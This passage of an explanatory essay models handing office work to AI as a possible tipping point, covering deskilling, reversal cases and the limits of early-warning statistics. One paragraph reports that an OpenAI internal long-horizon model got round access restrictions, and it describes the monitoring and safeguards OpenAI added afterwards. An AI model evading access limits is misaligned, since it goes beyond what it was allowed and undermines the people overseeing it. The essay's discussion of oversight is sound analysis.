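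The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the system's removal. Their last phase also came an average of about 17 months after their first, and doctors in training would normally hope to improve in that time. A small loss of skill could have offset some of that improvement, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time itself.

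In both studies, the doctors still did most of the job. They guided the instrument, inspected the bowel and decided what to remove, while the AI system pointed out possible growths. A clerk who no longer reads claims at all loses much more practice, so even a firm finding of no harm among endoscopists would be weak evidence about what happens when people hand over a whole task.

AI can also help people learn. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it was unavailable. But Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which learners who had practised with a language model did worse than a control group in a later exam without it. The difference may depend on whether people use the system's answers as examples or as a substitute for working something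 out.

People who never learn a skill make delegation harder to undo than experts who get rusty. An experienced clerk might recover the skill with a few weeks of practice, as a rested horse could go back to the plough, but a clerk who has only ever approved the system's answers would have to learn it for the first time.

### Taking the work back

Some organisations have deliberately stopped delegating to AI. McDonald's spent several years developing a system with IBM to take drive-through orders. According to *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025), the system repeatedly misunderstood customers, adding 260 Chicken McNuggets to one order, and McDonald's eventually shut it down. Customers noticed the mistakes at once and posted videos of them. McDonald's also still had plenty of employees who could take orders, and it could train new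 ones quickly. An insurer whose AI wrongly refuses claims may have neither advantage, because customers do not always know that a refusal is wrong and new clerks take much longer to train.

OpenAI reversed a more advanced form of delegation in 2026. Its staff had been using an internal model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reports that the model sometimes got round restrictions on what it could access, which earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it did the following:

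- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can interrupt it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

The company then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

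The pause was possible because OpenAI was monitoring the model, had given it to a limited group, and could switch it off without anyone else's consent. Its staff had also worked without the model until shortly before. This is evidence that a company can interrupt delegation at an early stage, but OpenAI was preparing to use the model again, not to return its work to people permanently. The account comes from OpenAI itself and does not cover how much work stopped during the pause.

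Removing a machine does not always restore what came before it. By the time McCormick's factory gave up its moulding machines, the moulders' union was gone. If an insurance office cancelled its AI system and hired new clerks on short contracts, people would be settling claims again, but they might have less power than the old staff to object to a bad instruction. Institutions could therefore lose some of their ability to correct mistakes even if every handover of work were reversible.

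An office can keep R down by having staff continue to practise the work. Suppose the manager in the earlier example delegates at $9 a claim, but has clerks settle a random tenth of claims without seeing the system's answer. Those 5,000 claims cost $12 each instead of $9, which adds $15,000 a year, or about 3% of what the office would spend if AI settled everything. The office keeps people who can train others and check the system, and it learns how long the work takes without AI. The extra $15,000 a year is cheap if it prevents R from rising from $300,000 to $900,000.

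## Which differences would change the transition and its warning signs?

Having clerks settle a tenth of all claims costs little, but a manager may prefer not to spend even that until she sees a sign that the office is about to become dependent on its AI system. Whether her records would contain such a sign depends on how the four differences act together. A small equation makes this easier to work out.

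### One equation for gradual and abrupt change

This model is only an illustration. Nobody has fitted it to data on AI, and the numbers below are examples, not estimates.

dx/dt = x·(1 − x)·(a + c·x)

The variable x is the share of an office's decisions that the AI system actually makes, and time is measured in weeks. The constant a is the system's advantage over clerks when hardly anyone uses it, after accounting for its price, its mistakes and the effort of learning it, and is negative when clerks are the better choice. The constant c measures how strongly use leads to more use, for example because staff learn from each other, clerks lose practice, or the system recommends new uses for itself.

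If c is zero, this is the logistic equation with a in place of b. The share falls to zero while a is negative, climbs to 1 while a is positive, and reverses direction whenever a changes sign. Feedback adds a threshold at x = −a/c if a is negative and c is larger than |a| (a without its sign). Below the threshold the share falls back to zero, and above it use leads to enough further use to raise the share to 1. Once the AI system makes nearly all the decisions, a has to fall below −c before decisions return to clerks, so a larger c means more hysteresis.

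Suppose the system improves until a is 0.02.

| | No feedback (c = 0) | Feedback (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks for the share to go from 1% to 10% | 120 | 88 |
| Weeks to go from 10% to 90% | 220 | 47 |
| Value of a at which clerks get the decisions back | below 0 | below −0.2 |

The two offices take a similar time to reach 10%, although growth in the second is already speeding up. The first then takes more than four years to reach 90%, while the second takes less than a year.

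The last row of the table would matter if an investment boom ended. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model linked technologies, each of which grows logistically towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. Once the model includes supply, demand and investment, strong links between technologies or heavy investment can produce irregular booms and busts. They report that the model reproduces such a pattern in sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, which is weak evidence about AI. Suppose investors subsidise AI for a while, and *a* drops from 0.02 to −0.03 when they stop. Without feedback, the decisions drift back to the clerks. With *c* at 0.2, the threshold is 15%, and an office already past it keeps delegating at the higher price.

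### The same slowing before both

While a is still negative, imagine that illness among the staff lifts the AI share slightly above zero. When x is small, x² is negligible, and the equation reduces to

dx/dt ≈ a·x

The excess therefore shrinks at the rate |a|. As the system improves and a approaches zero, recovery slows and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises towards 1. The feedback c no longer appears in the equation, so the slowing is the same whether the change that follows is gradual and reversible or abrupt and hard to undo. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports the same limitation in ecology.

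Two recent papers propose ways to extract more information from the data. *Temporal Matrix Scale Invariance and the Classification of Tipping Points* (2026) derives a statistic from many variables at once that is meant to distinguish recoverable changes from catastrophic ones, but leaves empirical tests to later work. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tests whether variance is rising in a straight line or along a power law, a curve that gets steeper and steeper as it nears a particular point. If the power law fits better, the method estimates where that point lies. This should prevent some false alarms, but it would not help to tell the two offices apart, because variance near zero use grows in proportion to 1/|a| in both if disturbances stay the same size.

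Large disturbances reveal more about the feedback, c, than small ones do. In an office where a is −0.1 and c is 0.4, the threshold is 25%. If the share jumps to 2%, it initially shrinks by about 9% of its value a week. If it jumps to 20%, it initially shrinks by only 1.6% a week. Without feedback, the two rates would be about 10% and 8%. A manager could therefore learn something about c by comparing the recovery after a quiet holiday week with the recovery after a serious staff shortage, although a large enough shortage would push the office past the threshold.

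### What tasks and equipment do to the record

Because AI takes over tasks one at a time, each use has its own value of a. Suppose an economy has 100 equally sized uses, each of which passes from people to AI within a year, with the dates spread evenly over twenty years. The national share then rises gradually, by about five percentage points a year, much as dial telephones spread gradually across the United States while individual towns changed over all at once. Since only a few uses are near their thresholds at any time, the national figures would also show little of the slowing down that can precede an abrupt change.

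Forecasters would have to choose which uses of AI to watch. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, simulated networks whose members influence their neighbours and tip at different times. Watching five well-chosen members could give at least as good a warning as watching all of them. The best five depended on the direction of the change and how far it had gone. When members began in the low state, it made sense to watch those that had not yet tipped but were most influenced by their neighbours. In insurance, these might be the offices that still rely on clerks but compete mainly with offices that don't.

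Links between offices can also cause a change without warning signs appearing in any single office beforehand. Boettiger and colleagues describe vegetation models in which a local change starts to spread once rainfall passes a certain level, even though each patch is still far from its own threshold. An insurance industry might tip in the same way if every firm had to match the prices of the first firm to delegate.

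Comparing many offices at one moment could partly replace a long record of one office. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, found that the ordinary variance between members of a network often fell as a tipping point approached, because it mostly reflected permanent differences between them. When they subtracted each member's own earlier level, the variance rose on average in all ten simulated situations, and this measure still worked well when they left out up to 80% of the members. A regulator could try this on several hundred insurance offices, but it would need records from well before the change, and so far the evidence comes only from simulations.

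Equipment affects the record differently because the stock in use responds slowly to new purchases. If equipment lasts 15 years on average, the stock has a monthly autocorrelation of about 0.994 even if buyers return to their old habits within a week. Monthly tractor counts would therefore always change slowly, and a further loss of resilience among buyers would be very hard to detect. A log of who settles each claim does not have this lag. In this respect, warning signs should be easier to find in software than in farm machinery, as long as the change leaves enough time to look for them.

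### How much data a warning needs

Rapid improvement makes a rise faster and so shortens the record available before the change. The lag-1 autocorrelation is

ρ = exp(−r·Δt)

where r is the recovery rate and Δt is the time between observations. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, give its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, as about √((1 − ρ²)/n) for n observations.

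Suppose the recovery rate in the insurance office falls from 0.5 to about 0.22 a week. In weekly data, the autocorrelation then rises from 0.61 to 0.80. The table shows how clearly this rise would stand out in records of different lengths. A change that leaves a 390-week record would leave 130 weeks if it happened three times as fast, and 26 weeks if it happened 15 times as fast.

| Record | Observations | Rise in autocorrelation | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
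|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 weeks, weekly | 390 | 0.19 | 0.040 | 4.8 |
| 130 weeks, weekly | 130 | 0.19 | 0.070 | 2.8 |
| 26 weeks, weekly | 26 | 0.19 | 0.156 | 1.2 |
| 26 weeks, daily | 182 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 1.4 |

Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. The rise would be clear in seven and a half years of data but undetectable in half a year. At three times the speed, roughly how much faster AI has spread than the tractor, it would still be detectable. These figures overstate how well the method works because they treat the earlier value of 0.61 as exactly known. If the office had to estimate that value from a record of the same length, the rise would be 3.8 standard errors with 390 weeks of data and 1.0 with 26.

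The last row may seem surprising, since daily sampling provides seven times as many observations and hardly helps. The reason is that each day closely resembles the day before. With more frequent sampling, the autocorrelation is near 1 both before and after the change, and the gap between the two values shrinks to about (r₀ − r₁)·Δt, where r₀ is the old recovery rate and r₁ the new one. For a record of length T, the standard error shrinks to about Δt·√(2r₀/T). Dividing one by the other removes Δt:

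(r₀ − r₁)·√(T/(2r₀))

For 26 weeks this comes to about 1.4. Recording the share every minute would not raise it, because useful evidence comes from separate disturbances and recoveries, and only a limited number of these occur in half a year.

The same formula gives a much later warning for institutions that recover slowly. If the two recovery rates were 0.5 and 0.22 per year instead of per week, the rise would take about fifty years to reach two standard errors. Warning statistics therefore suit habits that return to normal within days or weeks, such as which system a clerk opens first, but are much less suitable for a profession's training, a body of law or the balance of power between a state and its citizens, which matter most to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

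Conditions also have to stay roughly constant while someone collects each estimate. A window of 26 weeks covers two doublings of METR's time horizon at its recent pace, so the system could be very different by the end. That is a problem only if *a* follows the newest models' abilities. If habits and rules hold adoption back, as they seem to have done so far, *a* may change much more slowly.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen studied a system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north, and estimated that it could collapse around 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2034 to 2128. In their model, the approach to the tipping point takes 110 years, but the warning sign is useful for only part of that time. When variance is measured over a 50-year window, its rise becomes detectable about 47 years before the end of the approach. From about 16 years before the end, a chance disturbance is likely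 to tip the currents within the span of a single window, so the statistic is no longer useful. If the same approach took 11 years, it would end long before there was enough data to fill the first window.

Experiments confirm that faster change shortens the warning. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports an experiment that raised a voltage towards a tipping point at various speeds. The warning time based on autocorrelation was proportional to the speed raised to the power −0.76, so tripling the speed would leave 43% of the warning time, and a fifteenfold increase would leave 13%. Nobody knows whether the exponent applies outside that apparatus. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports a smaller effect in laboratory populations of a microscopic predator. For the best indicators, the proportion of correct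 alarms minus the proportion of false ones was about 0.7 when food declined slowly and 0.6 when it declined fast.

Faster change can make warning signs easier to detect when the record covers a fixed period. In *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) simulated populations that were harvested more and more heavily. Slow changes generally gave stronger signals in the full records, because those records were longer. But when every record was cut to about its last 240 points, fast changes gave stronger signals, because the population had moved further from its original condition in that time. A fixed two-year log of AI use is like these shortened records. Rapid improvement in AI would make any loss of resilience within those two years easier to see, but would leave less time to act on it.

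### A threshold that approaches without slowing

Handing decisions over to AI affects the transition mainly through c. If an AI system advises on its own use, audits its own results, or replaces the clerks who could have objected, each handover makes the next more likely. Ordinary technologies, such as the electric cars that Boulton and colleagues studied, also have a positive c. How AI differs from them depends on how large its c is and whether c grows as people delegate more important decisions.

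A growing c could be dangerous because it lowers the threshold without changing the recovery rate. If a stays at −0.1 and c is 0.2, the threshold is at 50%, so the office recovers from a bad week that pushes the AI share to 20%. When c reaches 1, the threshold is at 10%, and the same bad week leads to a complete handover. In both cases small disturbances fade at a rate of 0.1 a week and the weekly autocorrelation is about 0.90, so a manager who watched only the usual statistics would see no change.

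The statistics could even improve as the threshold came closer. If clerks corrected small excesses more promptly while c was growing, the recovery rate would rise. Titus and Gelbaum simulated a related case, in which a cooperative species loses its territory to a competitor. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half before the collapse, and none of the 5,000 simulated populations survived. They add that slowing and speeding up can cancel out, leaving no visible trend.

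The other difficulty is that nobody may be recording x. Signatures do not show who really decides, so the office has to measure something else, such as how often clerks change a recommendation. How well that works depends on what the measure responds to. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* modelled a predator whose prey has juvenile and adult stages. Near a collapse, random changes in the juvenile death rate produced a warning only in the number of juveniles, and random changes in the adult death rate produced no warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds more generally that stable movements in other variables can mask the slowing, so the absence of a clear signal is not evidence of safety.

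In the insurance office, the number of overruled recommendations could stay steady while clerks lost the ability to recognise bad ones. In the laboratory study of predators, predictions generally improved when the researchers considered the animals' body size as well as their numbers. Similarly, the office could regularly test how accurately clerks settle claims without the system, which might partly remedy the problem.

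### Other ways the signs can fail

A court ruling, a cyberattack or a competitor's free product could change *a* overnight, with no slowing beforehand. Other changes happen through rate-induced tipping, in which conditions move faster than a system can adjust, although it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. The equation above cannot produce this, because its resting point stays at zero whatever happens to *a*, but a model of the office with a second variable could. If the AI system took on new kinds of claims over five years, the clerks might learn to audit each kind, but over five months they might lose track and never catch up.

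*Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) analysed an example in which autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the system would be expected to tip, and variance rose even later. However, the simulated systems tipped somewhat after the expected time, so the statistics could still give a short warning.

Disturbances can also change while the recovery rate stays the same. If AI companies release more striking products each year, the spikes in use become larger and variance rises. If news coverage of each release lasts longer, autocorrelation rises too. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures memory over longer periods and is less easily distorted by slow drifts. But it generally needs a longer record, and rapid change makes long records scarce.

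False alarms are as much of a problem as missed ones. Research on honeybee colonies is a useful test because it compared colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, first simulated colonies whose collapse involves slowing. When they sampled often enough over 10,000 days, the signals became statistically significant after about 1,600 days. In one-year records, they found no lasting signal at any sampling rate, which fits the arithmetic above.

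They then examined ten real hives in northern Italy. Mites destroyed five colonies, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each statistic on a scale where 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 in daily temperatures and 0.38 in readings taken every 20 minutes. Variance scored 0.32 and 0.53, and average temperature did best, with 0.57 and 0.66. With only ten hives, guessing would often score between 0.3 and 0.7, so the study cannot show that any of these statistics is better or worse than another. It does show that upward trends also appeared in healthy colonies.

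Proverbio and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results, two of which could easily apply to AI. Hive temperature was a poor guide to a colony's strength, just as who signs a decision is a poor guide to who has real authority over it. The disturbances were also correlated over long periods, as changes in public attention to AI probably are.

Evidence from past collapses can make warning statistics look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) considers stable systems that collapse by chance. Just before such a collapse, a series of random disturbances pushes the system away from its usual state, which can raise both autocorrelation and variance. Researchers who collect only records that end in collapse can therefore find warning signs even in systems whose recovery from disturbances was not slowing down. The studies of electric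 cars are open to this criticism because they mostly covered markets that had changed or appeared to be changing.

Most of the alarms from a fairly accurate test can still be false if tipping points are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 industries are approaching one, and that a test detects 80% of those but also gives a false alarm in 20% of the rest. It will raise 23 alarms, of which 4 are correct. Boettiger and colleagues point out that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An alarm that is wrong about five times in six would not justify banning AI from an industry, but it would justify having clerks settle a tenth of the claims for a year.

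### The four differences compared

Improvement and delegated decisions could weaken the warning signs the most, and a large c would make the handover abrupt and hard to reverse. Nobody has yet measured c for AI, or how quickly a is rising in a particular kind of work, so the last column of the table lists observations that would help to estimate both.

| Difference | Pace | Shape | Warning signs | What would show that it matters |
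|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces tasks | Easy uses change early, while linked or difficult tasks delay the rest | Many separate changes add up to a smooth national curve | Weak in national averages, possibly visible in single uses | Single uses switch within months while the total rises steadily |
| AI spreads as software | No wait for old equipment to wear out, though habits and rules still cause delay | Little effect, except when many users reach the same limit on computing | Easier to see in records of use, but with less time to collect them | Offices change how much they use AI within weeks of a change in price or quality |
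| AI improves during adoption | Faster, if organisations keep up with new models | May outrun people's ability to adjust | Fewer separate recoveries to observe before the change | Use jumps after each new model, and audits fall further behind |
| AI takes over decisions | Slow at first, then much faster if c is large | Abrupt and hard to reverse if c is large | The threshold can approach without any slowing, and official records may hide the change | Offices that have delegated more hand over new decisions faster at the same price and quality, and recover unusually slowly from large disturbances |
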